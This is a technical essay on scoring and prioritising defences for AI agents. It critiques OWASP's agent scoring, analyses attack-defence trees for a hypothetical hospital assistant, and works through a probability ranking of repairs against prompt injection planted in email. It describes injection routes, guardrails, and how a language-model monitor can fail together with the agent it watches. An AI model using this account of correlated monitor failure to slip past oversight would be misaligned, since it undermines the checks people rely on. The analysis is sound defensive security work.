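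Westcott considers the method impractical for most organisations because it requires a detailed understanding of the agent, knowledge of AI security and a model of the likely threats. He expects only the developers of AI products to have this expertise, but the organisations that deploy the agents control much of what the factors measure. Spektion sells monitoring of running software as an alternative, but its objection about expertise is fair. The errors in OWASP's own factor scores suggest that even specialists find the scale hard to apply.

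Westcott's other objection is the work of keeping scores up to date. OWASP wants teams to reassess an agent after any material change to its models, tools, memory or connections. He counted 555 releases of OpenAI's Codex between January and mid-July 2026, and estimates that if 3% of them made a relevant change, a team would have to rescore each vulnerability at least 15 times.

The 3% is an assumption. Much of the work would be repetitive, and teams could reduce it by keeping one set of factor scores for each agent and recalculating all its findings whenever those scores change. This departs from OWASP's instruction to score the factors separately for each vulnerability, but it would also stop two assessors from giving the same agent different scores.

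## An attack–defence tree for a hospital assistant

An attack–defence tree is a diagram that starts from a harm an attacker wants to cause, branches into the steps that lead to it, and attaches each defence to the step it makes harder. OWASP's scoring system combines all the defences around an agent into a single mitigation factor, whereas a tree shows them separately, so a team can compare how each one affects a whole attack path. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Neha Nagaraja and Hayretdin Bahsi build such trees for a hospital's AI assistant and score them with part of the CVSS formula.

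The hospital system is hypothetical. Nagaraja and Bahsi did not attack a working assistant or measure success rates, so their results depend on how well they chose the steps, the scores and the rules for combining them.

### The system and its three harms

Patients and clinicians type questions into a web application. An orchestrator, the system's agent, plans the task, fetches health records, calls outside services such as translators and clinical databases, and sends a prepared prompt to a language model. The orchestrator also keeps intermediate results in memory for later steps.

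A companion paper, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), divides this system into eight zones of trust. It treats every data flow between zones as a possible attack route and assumes that flows within a zone are secure. This assumption is safe only if the zones are small. For example, OpenAI's agents passed stolen credentials to one another through a package service that many workloads shared.

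The study builds one tree for each of three harms: an attacker changes medical guidance, leaks health records, or stops people from reaching the records in time. The trees have 15 main branches in total, covering ordinary intrusions, attacks on the model itself, and manipulation through text.

Each path through the tree has three parts. The precondition is something that must already have gone wrong, such as an attacker taking over a clinician's account. The execution is the attack this makes possible, such as a prompt injection. The impact is the resulting harm, such as a recommendation for the wrong drug. Each defence addresses one of these parts. Stronger logins make the precondition harder to meet, guardrails on prompts make the attack harder to carry out, and narrower access to records limits the harm.

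A hijacked account can lead to both a changed treatment and a leaked record, so the same step appears in more than one tree. The study therefore scores only the difficulty of each step and adds the impact once, at the top of each tree. Adding it at every step would count the same harm several times.

### Scoring a step

The difficulty score is the exploitability part of CVSS version 3.1:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

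FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns CVSS, assigns a fixed number to each possible answer.

| Factor | What the assessor judges | Values |
|---|---|---|
| AV, attack vector | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local access 0.55, physical contact 0.20 |
| AC, attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
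| PR, privileges required | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| UI, user interaction | Whether somebody else has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

The privilege values apply when the damage stays within one security authority, which the study assumes throughout. A higher E means an easier attack. The maximum is 3.89, for a network attack that has low complexity and needs no privileges or user interaction.

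E, like the full CVSS score, gives only a ranking, not a probability, because FIRST tuned the formula to match the severity groups its experts had assigned to real vulnerabilities.

### Combining the steps

If an attacker can choose between several routes, the group gets the maximum of their scores, because the attacker will take the easiest. If an attack needs several steps, it gets the minimum, because the hardest step limits the attacker. For a path with preconditions P and execution V, this gives:

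E(path) = min(E(P), E(V))

The study first replaces the attack complexity of the execution step with the complexity shared by most of the preconditions, on the grounds that a difficult foothold makes the next step difficult too.

Finally, it adds the impact. Each harm counts as a total loss of one property: integrity for changed guidance, confidentiality for leaked records and availability for blocked access. CVSS assigns a total loss the value 0.56, so the impact is always 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The sum of impact and exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, is a score on the CVSS scale from 0 to 10.

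### Prompt injection, before and after treatment

To change medical guidance through prompt injection, the modelled attacker must first control what reaches the language model. The study lists five ways to do this and a set of security controls against each.

| Way to control the prompt | E before | Controls | E after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack a user's account | 2.84 | Multi-factor login and short-lived session tokens | 0.71 |
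| Take over a user's computer | 3.89 | Sessions tied to approved devices | 1.62 |
| Be a malicious user | 2.84 | Fewer functions for each role | 1.23 |
| Steal a session or API key | 2.07 | Fewer permissions for each key | 0.90 |
| Intercept the web session | 2.22 | Stricter encryption and certificate checks | 1.62 |

Before risk treatment, the easiest way to meet the preconditions is to take over a user's computer, so they score 3.89. The injection also scores 3.89, whether the attacker types the instructions or plants them in an outside source. The minimum of the two is 3.89, and adding the impact gives 7.5, which is High.

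The study then compares four treatments.

| Treatment | Preconditions | Injection | Path | Score with impact | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | none |
| Harden one precondition (user's computer) | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all five preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Guardrails on the injection only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
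| Harden all five and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Hardening the user's computer gains little because attackers can switch to a hijacked account or a malicious user, both of which score 2.84. Hardening any one of the other four preconditions instead would have gained nothing, because attackers could still have used the user's computer, which scores 3.89.

The guardrails put incoming text into a standard form, keep instructions and data in separate fields, and apply rules against attempts to override the system's instructions. The study assumes that they raise attack complexity from low to high, which lowers the injection step's score from 3.89 to 2.22. Adding human approval for high-impact actions lowers that step's score to 1.62, but the path's score doesn't change because the hardened preconditions already limit it to 1.62.

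Execution controls sometimes do as well as infrastructure controls. In the branch where attackers insert tasks into the orchestrator or corrupt its memory, hardening every precondition gives 1.62, and so do execution controls alone, such as a list of permitted tasks and signed responses from other agents. The execution controls have cost levels of 2–4, compared with 3–4 for the preconditions.

### Costs and the bottleneck

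The cost scale has four levels, based on engineering effort, new infrastructure, continuing operations and inconvenience to users. Level 1 is a small configuration change that one engineer can make and users don't notice. Level 2 adds a lightweight service or library, and perhaps a small extra step for some users. Level 3 needs several teams and often new keys or certificates to manage, as multi-factor login does. Level 4 is an organisation-wide programme. The study puts human approval at this level because the hospital would have to staff it permanently.

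These levels are ranks, so a team cannot add them up or divide a reduction in E by them, although one of the study's research questions concerns the greatest reduction "per unit cost". The ranges also do not show how much work a treatment involves. Hardening one precondition has a cost of 3 and hardening all five has a cost of 2–3, so the second is rated no higher, even though it includes the first and adds five other controls.

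Nagaraja and Bahsi advise investing at the bottleneck, the stage with the lower of the two scores, because that score sets the score of the path. Once one stage is hard enough, they argue, further controls on the other are "double-paying". They still see a place for human approval as a safeguard in clinical work, but the score does not justify adding it.

The maximum rule sensibly directs effort to the easiest of several alternative routes, but the minimum rule directs it to the hardest stage of an attack. After the hospital hardens all five preconditions, the injection is the easier stage, at 2.22 against 1.62, yet small improvements to its defences don't change the combined score. The rule would instead have the team harden the preconditions further. That saves money if that stage stops the attacker, but leaves the hospital poorly protected if it doesn't.

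### No credit for a second layer

When a path has one strong control, the minimum is the same whether the second control is weak or equally strong. Multiplying the probabilities that each layer fails would account for both controls, but it requires success rates that CVSS does not provide.

The same problem affects controls on a single route. Short-lived tokens without multi-factor login would lower account hijacking from 2.84 to 1.62. Two other hardened preconditions also score 1.62, so the path would score the same with or without multi-factor login. A hospital that relied on the score would leave out multi-factor login. Guardrails have a similar limit. Attack complexity has only two values, so once the first guardrail raises it to high, a second cannot raise it further.

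FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* instead lets an analyst score a chain by combining its easiest exploitability with its worst impact. In its example, a flaw with an exploitability score of 2.84 lets a remote attacker run code if a user interacts, and a second flaw, with a score of 1.83, then gives a local user full control of the machine. FIRST uses 2.84 because the first flaw supplies the local access that the second needs, and the chain scores 8.8. The hospital study's rule would take the minimum, 1.83, and give 7.8. FIRST's method suits chains in which each step enables the next, while the minimum makes more sense for separate obstacles that remain in place whatever the attacker has already achieved.

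### Monitoring and smaller losses

Alerts, logs and audits leave E unchanged by design. Nagaraja and Bahsi accept that these controls reduce risk by shortening an intrusion, but point out that they do not make it harder for a single attack to succeed. This is consistent with CVSS and separates the two benefits. But a team that ranks purchases by the change in E will put every alert last, even though a better response to the alert of 27 June in the Hugging Face breach might have stopped the agents two weeks before they broke in.

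The study also draws this boundary inconsistently. It counts short-lived session tokens as a reduction in exploitability because they give an attacker less time, but it gives no credit for changing secret keys frequently, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. A monitor that blocks an action before it runs, like Claude Code's checker, should count as a guardrail because it can make the attack itself fail.

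The treatments also hold impact fixed, so they give no credit for limiting the damage. If the hospital restricts the assistant's access so that a leak exposes too little to cause serious harm, an assessor can lower the confidentiality loss from high to low. The impact then falls to 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41. Even with exploitability at its maximum of 3.89, the score drops from 7.5 to 5.3, the same as after hardening all five preconditions on the injection path. Narrower access should be included in the comparison, especially because it also helps against attack routes missing from the tree.

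### A missing route that reverses the order

One such route is already known. In the study's tree, even an attacker who plants instructions in a knowledge base must first gain control of the prompt through one of the five preconditions, but in EchoLeak the attacker only had to send an email. The companion paper gives a more realistic precondition for this kind of injection, which is that the system uses outside content without cleaning it first.

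If the hospital adds planted text as a separate route, and planting it requires no account and no unusual conditions, the route scores 3.89. Hardening the original five preconditions, which had looked like the best treatment, then leaves the whole path at 3.89 because the attacker can avoid all of them. Guardrails, the cheaper treatment, are now the better choice because they still lower the path to 2.22, assuming, as the study does, that they work on planted text as well as typed text.

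The tree's completeness matters more than the choice between 1.62 and 2.22. An incomplete tree overstates the value of defences on the routes it contains, and no combining rule can correct for that.

### Closing one of two doors

The adjustment for attack complexity causes a separate error. In a small example that illustrates treatment, an attacker can reach an injection step by either of two routes, both with low complexity. The injection needs low privileges and no user interaction, so its score is:

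8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84

A defender then hardens the first route, which raises its complexity to high. The second route stays as it was. One route now has high complexity and one has low, and the study's rule treats a tie as high. The injection step becomes:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.62

The score has fallen by 43%, but the attack is unchanged for an attacker who uses the second route. If that route's own score is at least 2.84, the path's score should have stayed at 2.84.

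Nagaraja and Bahsi call this way of settling ties "conservative". In a security assessment, a conservative assumption normally makes an uncertain danger look greater, but this one makes it look smaller. It also conflicts with their practice elsewhere, because they take the worst case when several known vulnerabilities could represent the same step. FIRST likewise requires an analyst who publishes only one of several applicable scores to choose the highest. Perhaps Nagaraja and Bahsi mean that they are cautious about claiming an attack is easy, but a defender needs to avoid underestimating the danger.

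Ties are only part of the problem, because attackers don't choose a route by vote. Suppose a system has one easy route, and someone discovers a second, difficult one. The system is now slightly less secure, but the two routes produce a tie, so the rule lowers the score of the next step. FIRST removed a similar fault from CVSS itself. In version 3.0, some changes that should have raised a score lowered it, for example from 5.6 to 5.5.

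A team can fix this by scoring each route from start to finish, using that route's own complexity for the execution step, and then taking the maximum. In the small example, this gives 2.84 before and after. The published results for the prompt-injection path do not change, because the preconditions alone hold its score at 2.84 when the hospital hardens one of them and at 1.62 when it hardens all five.

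### Thirteen branches with the same score

Before treatment, 13 of the 15 branches score 7.5. The exceptions are intercepting the web session (5.9) and flooding the model with prompts (6.5). A hospital therefore cannot use these scores to decide whether to deal first with stolen sessions, a tampered model or an overloaded orchestrator.

Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that the clustering follows from their deliberate choices to select serious attacks that work over a network, assume no initial defences, and give each harm one high impact. They see the score mainly as a way to compare treatments, and warn that equal scores do not mean equal risks or the same remedy. For example, the trees show that prompt injection depends on users' devices and weak guardrails, whereas orchestration errors depend on integrity checks and isolated memory.

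This answers the objection for a team choosing between defences on one path, but it doesn't help a team choose between paths. The combining rules make the clustering worse, because a whole group of alternatives scores 3.89, the highest possible exploitability, if just one route in it does.

The scores treat a changed treatment, a leaked record and an outage as equally bad, but this is easier to fix. FIRST lets users give more weight to a property that matters more to them, and in its guide it recommends a high integrity requirement for data used directly in health decisions. With that setting, the impact of changed guidance rises to 6.42 × 1.5 × 0.56 = 5.39, and the prompt-injection path scores 9.3 (Critical). The three harms would count equally again if the hospital also set high requirements for confidentiality and availability.

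In the companion paper, Nagaraja and Bahsi rate both likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them. A recoverable injury to one patient has an impact of 3, and a threat to life has an impact of 5. These ratings rely more on judgement than the CVSS method does, but they distinguish harms that it scores equally. A hospital could use the ratings to choose which attack path to address and the tree to choose defences along that path.

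### Borrowed vulnerabilities

The hospital assistant has not been built, so it has no CVEs of its own. The study instead gives each step the exploitability of a published vulnerability that involves a similar attack, and uses an analogy where it finds no match. The CVE for prompt flooding had no official CVSS 3.1 score, so the study derived one.

The results can depend heavily on these stand-ins. Taking over a user's computer is the only precondition for prompt injection that scores 3.89. If its stand-in had required low privileges, it would have scored 2.84, the path would have started at 6.5, and hardening that precondition alone would have gained nothing.

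Some matches are also loose. In the study, attackers may hijack accounts through phishing, which needs a victim to act, but the stand-in for this attack requires no user interaction and assumes the attacker already has low privileges. FIRST normally expects no privileges for attacks based on social engineering. Correcting both ratings happens to leave the score at 2.84, because low privileges and required interaction both have the value 0.62.

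No stand-in reflects how well the hospital's chosen model resists injection. The injection step starts at 3.89 for every model, even though Gray Swan's public tracker shows large differences between models.

Nagaraja and Bahsi say the stand-ins were the best data available at the design stage, and that estimates without them would have been vague. They accept that version 3.1 cannot express some AI-specific problems, such as agents caught in endless loops, and suggest repeating the work with version 4.0. Using known vulnerabilities makes each assumption visible, so another team can replace it. That team should test whether its preferred repair still ranks first with a different plausible stand-in before it spends money on that repair.

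### Shared controls

*LLM in the Middle* gives each threat a severity level, which helps a team find the worst threats but does not show which ones depend on the same weakness. In the hospital trees, weak authentication is a precondition in ten of the 15 branches: two that change medical guidance, one that leaks records and all seven that block access. A shared control that fixed it everywhere would help prevent all three harms. In practice, the hospital would need more than one repair, since clinicians and software services log in differently.

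Prompt injection also appears in all three trees. If the guardrails worked as assumed, they would lower one branch in each tree from 7.5 to 5.9. The companion paper identifies uncleaned content as another shared weakness, exploited by both injection through outside content and poisoning of the knowledge base.

A tree can also show which repairs only work together. All seven branches that block access share five preconditions. Two of these, weak authentication and interfaces that accept unlimited requests, score 3.89. Fixing either one leaves the other open, so neither repair alone changes any score, and a team that tested one repair at a time would reject both. If the hospital lowers both to 2.84 or less, no branch can exceed 2.84 on that measure, and the overall scores of six of the seven fall from 7.5 to at most 6.5.

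The branches leading to a harm are alternatives, so the maximum rule applies to them too. Lowering prompt injection to 1.62 leaves the overall exploitability for changed medical guidance at 3.89, because attackers can still exploit badly managed sessions, the orchestrator or the model's files. The hospital has to treat all four branches to lower the overall figure, so controls that cover several branches are more valuable than the study's separate results suggest.

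## A worked ranking of five repairs to one support agent

The hospital study scored a path by its hardest stage, so a second layer of defence often did not change the score. Multiplying probabilities takes the second layer into account, but requires someone to estimate them. The following example applies this method to the online shop's support agent, using invented numbers, to show how the arithmetic works and which assumptions change the order of repairs.

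### Two paths to the customer table

On path A, an attacker plants text in an email to make the agent send out other customers' addresses. This works only if the model follows the planted text, the agent's permissions allow the query, the egress control lets the data out, and monitoring misses the transfer. On path B, an attacker exploits a flaw in the server that runs the agent and reads the customer table from there. This attacker bypasses the model and the agent's permissions but still has to get the data out. The egress control covers everything that leaves the server, including replies, and should let each customer's details go only to that customer.

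| Obstacle | Symbol | Chance that an attack gets past it | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's resistance to planted text | m | 0.2 | A |
| Permissions | p | 0.5 | A |
| Server software with a known flaw | v | 0.05 | B |
| Egress control | s | 0.4 | A and B |
| Monitoring | d | 0.5 | A and B |

Each probability applies only to attacks that have got past the earlier obstacles. Of 1,000 planted emails, 200 would fool the model, 100 of those would also get past the permissions, 40 would get past the egress control, and 20 would end in a leak. The product rule does the same calculation in one line per path:

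path A = m × p × s × d = 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02

path B = v × s × d = 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.01

If attackers try each path once and the two attempts are independent, the probability of at least one leak is:

P = 1 − (1 − mpsd)(1 − vsd) = 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.0298

The NIST report *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011) applies the same rule to ordinary networks. An attack graph shows how one successful step makes another possible. In one of the report's examples, an attacker has to take over a web server before attacking the database behind it. The first step succeeds with probability 0.2 and the second, once the first has succeeded, with probability 0.6, so the attacker reaches and compromises the database with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

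The symbols m and s describe different kinds of uncertainty. The same email may fail against the model once and succeed the next time, so m is a success rate. The egress control is ordinary code, so s mostly reflects the team's doubt about whether the control's rules have a gap an attacker can find.

### Five repairs compared

The team has five possible repairs, each of which changes one number.

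| Repair | Change | P that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten egress control | s from 0.4 to 0.1 | 0.0075 |
| Narrow permissions | p from 0.5 to 0.1 | 0.0140 |
| Move to a more resistant model | m from 0.2 to 0.05 | 0.0150 |
| Improve monitoring | d from 0.5 to 0.25 | 0.0150 |
| Patch the server | v from 0.05 to 0.005 | 0.0210 |

The egress repair ranks first because egress control lies on both paths, so improving it by a factor of four removes three quarters of the risk on each. The patch ranks last even though it improves its obstacle by a factor of ten, the largest proportional improvement of the five repairs. It removes nine tenths of the risk on path B but none on path A, which carries more risk.

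A repair does not rank first just because it covers both paths. Monitoring also lies on both paths, but repairing it only halves the risk, so it ties with the new model and ranks below the narrower permissions.

Singhal and Ou's largest example has a similar result. They add office workstations that can reach the database, and the probability that an attacker takes over the database rises to 0.47. Patching the web server lowers it only to 0.43, because attackers can go through the workstations instead. Patching the workstations lowers it to 0.12. A firewall rule that stops workstations from connecting to the database also lowers it to 0.12, but leaves the workstations as exposed as before.

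Paths that share a step are not independent, so Singhal and Ou use a more elaborate method to calculate the totals in their example. The shop's two paths share egress control and monitoring. If a gap in either one let both attacks through or neither, P would be 0.0290 instead of 0.0298. The difference is small because both attacks rarely succeed together.

Repeated attempts matter more. With twenty independent tries on each path, the probability of a leak is about 45% without repairs and 14% after the egress repair. The ranking of the five repairs stays the same, however, because more tries raise the probability of a leak whichever repair is made.

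### Ranking again after each repair

The five reductions in P add up to about 0.077, more than two and a half times the original risk. A team that credited each closed ticket with its separate reduction would therefore claim to have removed more risk than existed. Repairs on the same path overlap because when a model rarely obeys planted text, narrower permissions have fewer attacks to stop.

A repair's value is therefore its marginal value, the further reduction it brings given what the team has already done. The next table recalculates P each time the team finishes the best remaining repair.

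| Next repair | Nothing done yet | After egress | After egress and permissions | After egress, permissions and patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egress | 0.0075 | done | done | done |
| Permissions | 0.0140 | 0.0035 | done | done |
| Model | 0.0150 | 0.0037 | 0.0027 | 0.0005 |
| Monitoring | 0.0150 | 0.0037 | 0.0017 | 0.0006 |
| Patch | 0.0210 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | done |

Permissions come second, as in the original list. The patch rises from last place to third. By that point path A has a probability of 0.0010 and path B 0.0025, so the server flaw has become the easier way in.

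The new model and better monitoring also switch order. They start tied, then monitoring ranks higher while path B is the larger problem, and the new model ranks higher after the patch.

In this example, choosing the best next repair each time gives the best possible pair and set of three. This method can fail when two repairs help only when made together, as with the two weaknesses behind blocked access in the hospital trees, so a team should check pairs before it discards a repair that looks useless alone.

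The calculation so far assumes that attackers try both paths. A more selective attacker would try only the better one. Böhme and Moore (2010) use such an attacker in their model of security spending, "The Iterated Weakest Link". In each round the defender chooses which threats to protect against, and the attacker then exploits the cheapest remaining one if it is profitable. The attacker knows exactly what each attack would cost, but the defender is uncertain.

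If the shop's attacker always takes the path with the higher probability of success, the risk before any repair is path A's 0.02. At that point the patch has no value, because the attacker would not use the server flaw. After the egress and permissions repairs, the patch becomes the most valuable repair left, since it lowers the risk from 0.0025 to 0.0010. Böhme and Moore describe a similar shift by attackers in British payment card fraud. When banks introduced PINs for purchases, fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in transactions without the card rose sharply.

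Their model also supports delaying some repairs. In one calculation with 25 threats and moderate uncertainty, a defender with a single chance to invest buys 12 defences. A defender who can add more later starts with nine and waits to see where attackers strike. With waiting, attacks succeed in 6.1% of rounds instead of 2.4%, but the return on security spending rises from 31.2% to 52.8%.

The shop should be careful about waiting for attackers to find the next weakness. Böhme and Moore's calculation counts a $25,000 loss to the defender for each breach but, as they point out, leaves out losses to other people. A leak of the customer table would mostly harm the customers, and no later repair could recall the data. Waiting also helps only if the defender notices the attack, which is doubtful when a leak looks like an ordinary reply. The case for ranking the remaining repairs again after each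 one is much stronger than the case for waiting.

### When attackers already have an exploit

Suppose attackers start using a working exploit for the server flaw, and v rises from 0.05 to 0.5. Path B now has a probability of 0.1, and P rises to 0.118.

| Repair | P that remains |
|---|---|
| Patch | 0.0210 |
| Egress | 0.0299 |
| Monitoring | 0.0595 |
| Permissions | 0.1036 |
| Model | 0.1045 |

The patch moves from last to first. Narrowing permissions or switching to the new model would barely reduce P as a next step because neither affects path B. Once the team has installed the patch, narrower permissions would bring P to 0.0050 and tighter egress control would bring it to 0.0052, so even the shared control no longer ranks first when one of its two paths is nearly closed.

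A smaller change is enough to move the patch up the ranking. It passes the model and permissions when v reaches about 0.09, monitoring at about 0.11, and egress control at about 0.32. A team that is unsure whether v is 0.05 or 0.15 should not leave the patch until last, but it can still start with egress control if effort is no concern.

These values concern future attempts, so the team also has to check whether an intruder is already inside. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that, for the most urgent cases, CISA's guidance has agencies collect evidence before patching and complete both steps within 24 hours of the flaw being listed as exploited. The order matters because evidence in a computer's memory disappears when the machine shuts down.

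### Reduction per week of work

The repairs also take different amounts of work. With v back at 0.05, the next table shows each reduction in P divided by the weeks of work the repair takes, using invented numbers of weeks.

| Repair | Weeks | Reduction in P | Reduction per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress | 4 | 0.0223 | 0.0056 |
| Permissions | 2 | 0.0158 | 0.0079 |
| Model | 4 | 0.0148 | 0.0037 |
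| Monitoring | 3 | 0.0148 | 0.0050 |
| Patch | 0.5 | 0.0088 | 0.0176 |

The patch comes first again, this time because it is quick to apply. It gives the smallest total reduction but more than three times as much per week as egress control.

A team with four weeks could spend all of them on egress control, which is shared across paths and would bring P to 0.0075. Installing the patch and narrowing the permissions would take two and a half weeks and lower P further, to 0.0050, even though each of these repairs covers only one path.

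With six and a half weeks, the team can do all three repairs in any order, and P falls to 0.0012. The order still affects the risk before they finish. If the team starts with egress control, P stays at 0.0298 for four weeks. If it starts with the patch and then the permissions, P is down to 0.0050 after two and a half weeks.

Dividing by weeks makes sense here because both quantities have real units, unlike the cost levels in the hospital study. But ranking by this ratio can lead to the wrong choice when the number of weeks is fixed. With six weeks, the best choice is the patch, permissions and monitoring, at 0.0025. Egress control gives more per week than monitoring, but it doesn't fit in the time left after the patch and permissions. With so few repairs, a team can calculate the result for every combination that fits the time available.

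The estimates in weeks of engineering also leave out problems the repairs could cause for users. A strict egress rule might block a reply to a customer who asks the shop to send a parcel to a friend, and someone would have to handle the resulting complaints for as long as the rule exists.

### When the model and the monitor fail together

The product rule is correct only if each probability accounts for what has already happened on the path. Suppose the monitor is a language model that reads the customer's email along with the agent's actions. The team tests it separately on 1,000 planted emails, and it misses 500, a miss rate of 0.5. Of the 1,000 emails, 200 fool the agent, and the monitor misses 180 of these, because wording that makes a request look legitimate to one model often works on the other. On path A, only attacks that have fooled the agent reach the monitor, so d is 0.9.

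Path A then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.036, and P is 0.0456, about 50% higher than the team had calculated. Suppose also that the monitoring repair helps only on path B, since better rules and more alerts do not change which inputs mislead the monitor's model.

| Repair | P if layers fail independently | P if the model and monitor fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0298 | 0.0456 |
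| Egress | 0.0075 | 0.0115 |
| Permissions | 0.0140 | 0.0171 |
| Model | 0.0150 | 0.0189 |
| Patch | 0.0210 | 0.0370 |
| Monitoring | 0.0150 | 0.0408 |

Better monitoring falls from joint third to last, with a reduction of less than 0.005. The patch achieves almost twice that reduction in a sixth of the time. The team's separate test of the monitor would not have shown this.

There is evidence that real AI safeguards share failures in this way. Anthropic's chain-of-thought monitors missed its most serious incident because the model's mistaken reasoning misled them. People and models can also overlook the same things. Paid testers of Claude Code were even less likely than usual to reject a dangerous command if the automatic checker had allowed it. The testers caught so few dangerous commands overall that this overlap changed the combined result only slightly, but it would matter a lot for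 two layers that each looked strong.

Chemical engineers handle this problem with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They estimate how often something will start an accident, multiply that by the probability that each protective layer fails when needed, and compare the resulting frequency with a target (British Health and Safety Laboratory [HSL], 2016). The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) write that if they are not, analysts cannot use LOPA and need a more detailed method. Bridges and Dowell helped create LOPA, and they give examples of how companies break the independence rule.

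Some companies count a safety system with two sensors, two valves and one control unit as two separate systems. This lowers the calculated risk, but both still stop working if the control unit fails. The shop would make the same mistake if it counted its input filter and its monitor as separate defences when both called one model service and let everything through whenever that service was down.

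Bridges and colleagues also forbid counting the same work group twice in one scenario. If one person on the night shift both approves unusual replies and answers the alerts, the shop has only one human layer, because that person's fatigue can cause both safeguards to fail.

They also insist that a layer's failure rate must include everything that could disable the layer. A pressure relief valve may fail 0.1% to 2% of the time, but several companies found that staff had left a neighbouring shut-off valve closed 1% to 4% of the time, which makes the relief valve useless. A committee writing an industry guide therefore set the failure probability for this arrangement at 10% until a plant could prove a lower one. The same rule applies to egress controls. A failure rate for OpenAI's web proxy alone, for example, would have left out the open DNS resolver beside it.

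It is less clear how much credit a partly dependent layer deserves. The consultancy Primatech advises taking credit for only one of the layers that share a cause of failure. If the shop gives the monitor no credit on path A, P is 0.0496. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo‐independent protection layers in risk analysis* (2015) argues that ignoring such layers is too pessimistic, while assuming full independence may be too optimistic. The two assumptions give the shop a range for P of 0.0298 to 0.0496. Egress control ranks first and permissions second at both ends of that range. The team needs to know how strongly the model and monitor are linked only if it is considering spending money on the monitor.

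### The order from severity scores and from CISA's questions

Suppose the server flaw has a CVE and a CVSS score of 9.8, and the team gives the planted-text weakness 7.5, the score NVD gave EchoLeak. If the team sorts by severity, it will patch the server first and then address the planted text. But it can't use the score to choose among changing the model, narrowing the permissions, tightening egress control and improving monitoring, because all four respond to the same finding.

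CVSS gives 0 to any finding that has no direct impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. A gap in an egress list does no harm until something else goes wrong, so if the team scored the weak egress control and monitoring as separate findings, the repair that comes first in the calculation would come last or be left off the list.

A CVSS score doesn't account for which machines on a particular network can connect to the vulnerable one. Singhal and Ou's database flaw scores 8.5 in both of their networks, but the probability that an attacker takes over the database is 0.12 when only the web server can connect to it and 0.47 when the workstations can too.

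The questions in CISA's directive also put the patch first, but they cover more factors. The deadline is 14 days if the server faces the internet, the exploit gives total control, attackers cannot reliably automate the exploit, and the flaw is not in KEV. Once CISA lists the flaw as exploited, the deadline falls to three days and the directive adds a check for intrusion. The calculation responds the same way to a higher v, but the directive does not require the team to estimate any probability.

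The shop cannot use the directive to rank the other four repairs because they have no CVE. It could adapt the directive's questions to planted text, which would set a deadline for dealing with the weakness but would not help it choose among the four.

| Method | Order | Repairs it cannot order |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Patch, then planted text | Egress, permissions, model and monitoring among themselves |
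| CISA's questions | Patch, by a fixed deadline | The other four |
| P that remains | Egress, permissions, model and monitoring level, patch | None |
| Reduction per week | Patch, permissions, egress, monitoring, model | None |

A team that patched first would do well under two of the assumptions tested here, that the vulnerability is known to be exploited and that the patch takes little effort. Since patches often take little effort, severity scores and CISA's questions are a reasonable way to choose the first few days of work. They help much less with the following months, when the team must choose among four changes to the system's design.

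### Are the probabilities only guesses?

One objection is that the exercise makes guesses look more precise than they are, and Singhal and Ou's inputs support it. They use a fixed rule to convert CVSS ratings of attack complexity into probabilities, with high becoming 0.2, medium 0.6 and low 0.9. They put the chance that a careless employee visits a malicious website at 0.8, and they expect the system's administrator to supply such figures by answering multiple-choice questions.

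Process safety has more data than AI security, but according to Bridges and colleagues, LOPA gives an order-of-magnitude approximation even when analysts follow all its rules. The results for the shop's five repairs run from 0.0075 to 0.0210, less than a factor of three apart, so an estimate of that quality could not separate them. Attackers also study a system to find its weakest defence, whereas valve failures in a plant are not targeted.

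This is a good reason to distrust the value of P, but the team can rank the repairs without an accurate P. An error in s or d affects both paths and largely cancels out when the team compares repairs elsewhere. The ranking depends mostly on how likely path A is relative to path B. The egress repair removes 75% of the risk on both paths, and permissions remove 80% on path A only, so permissions come first only if path A is more than about 15 times as likely as path B. If the patch always removes 90% of path B's risk, it comes first only when path B is more than about five times as likely as path A. The shop estimates that path A is twice as likely as path B. Egress control would still be the best single repair if that ratio were seven times too low or nearly ten times too high.

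The ranking is much more sensitive to the estimate of what a repair will achieve. Egress control ranks first only if the new rules bring s below about 0.19. If s falls only to 0.3, because the rules still allow a service that forwards data as Microsoft Teams did in EchoLeak, P is 0.0224 and egress control comes last. The team should therefore give a range for every input, recalculate the order at both ends of each range, and focus its testing on the inputs that change the order. Here, attacking a prototype of the egress rules would be much more useful than further debate about m.

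Published error rates are a poor substitute for such tests. Bridges and colleagues warn against taking failure rates from a handbook, since a relief valve that handles clean gas is much more reliable than one exposed to acid. Injection rates for the same model also vary widely between tests, as they did for Claude, so the shop needs figures from its own mailbox and tools.

Testing whole paths avoids some of the guessing. The shop can set up a copy of the system with false customer records, send it planted emails and count how often the records leak. 500 varied emails should produce about 10 leaks if the layers on path A fail independently, and about 18 if the monitor shares the model's weakness. Independent layers would produce that many leaks only about 1% of the time. With 100 emails, the expected counts are 2 and 3.6, which are too close to tell apart.

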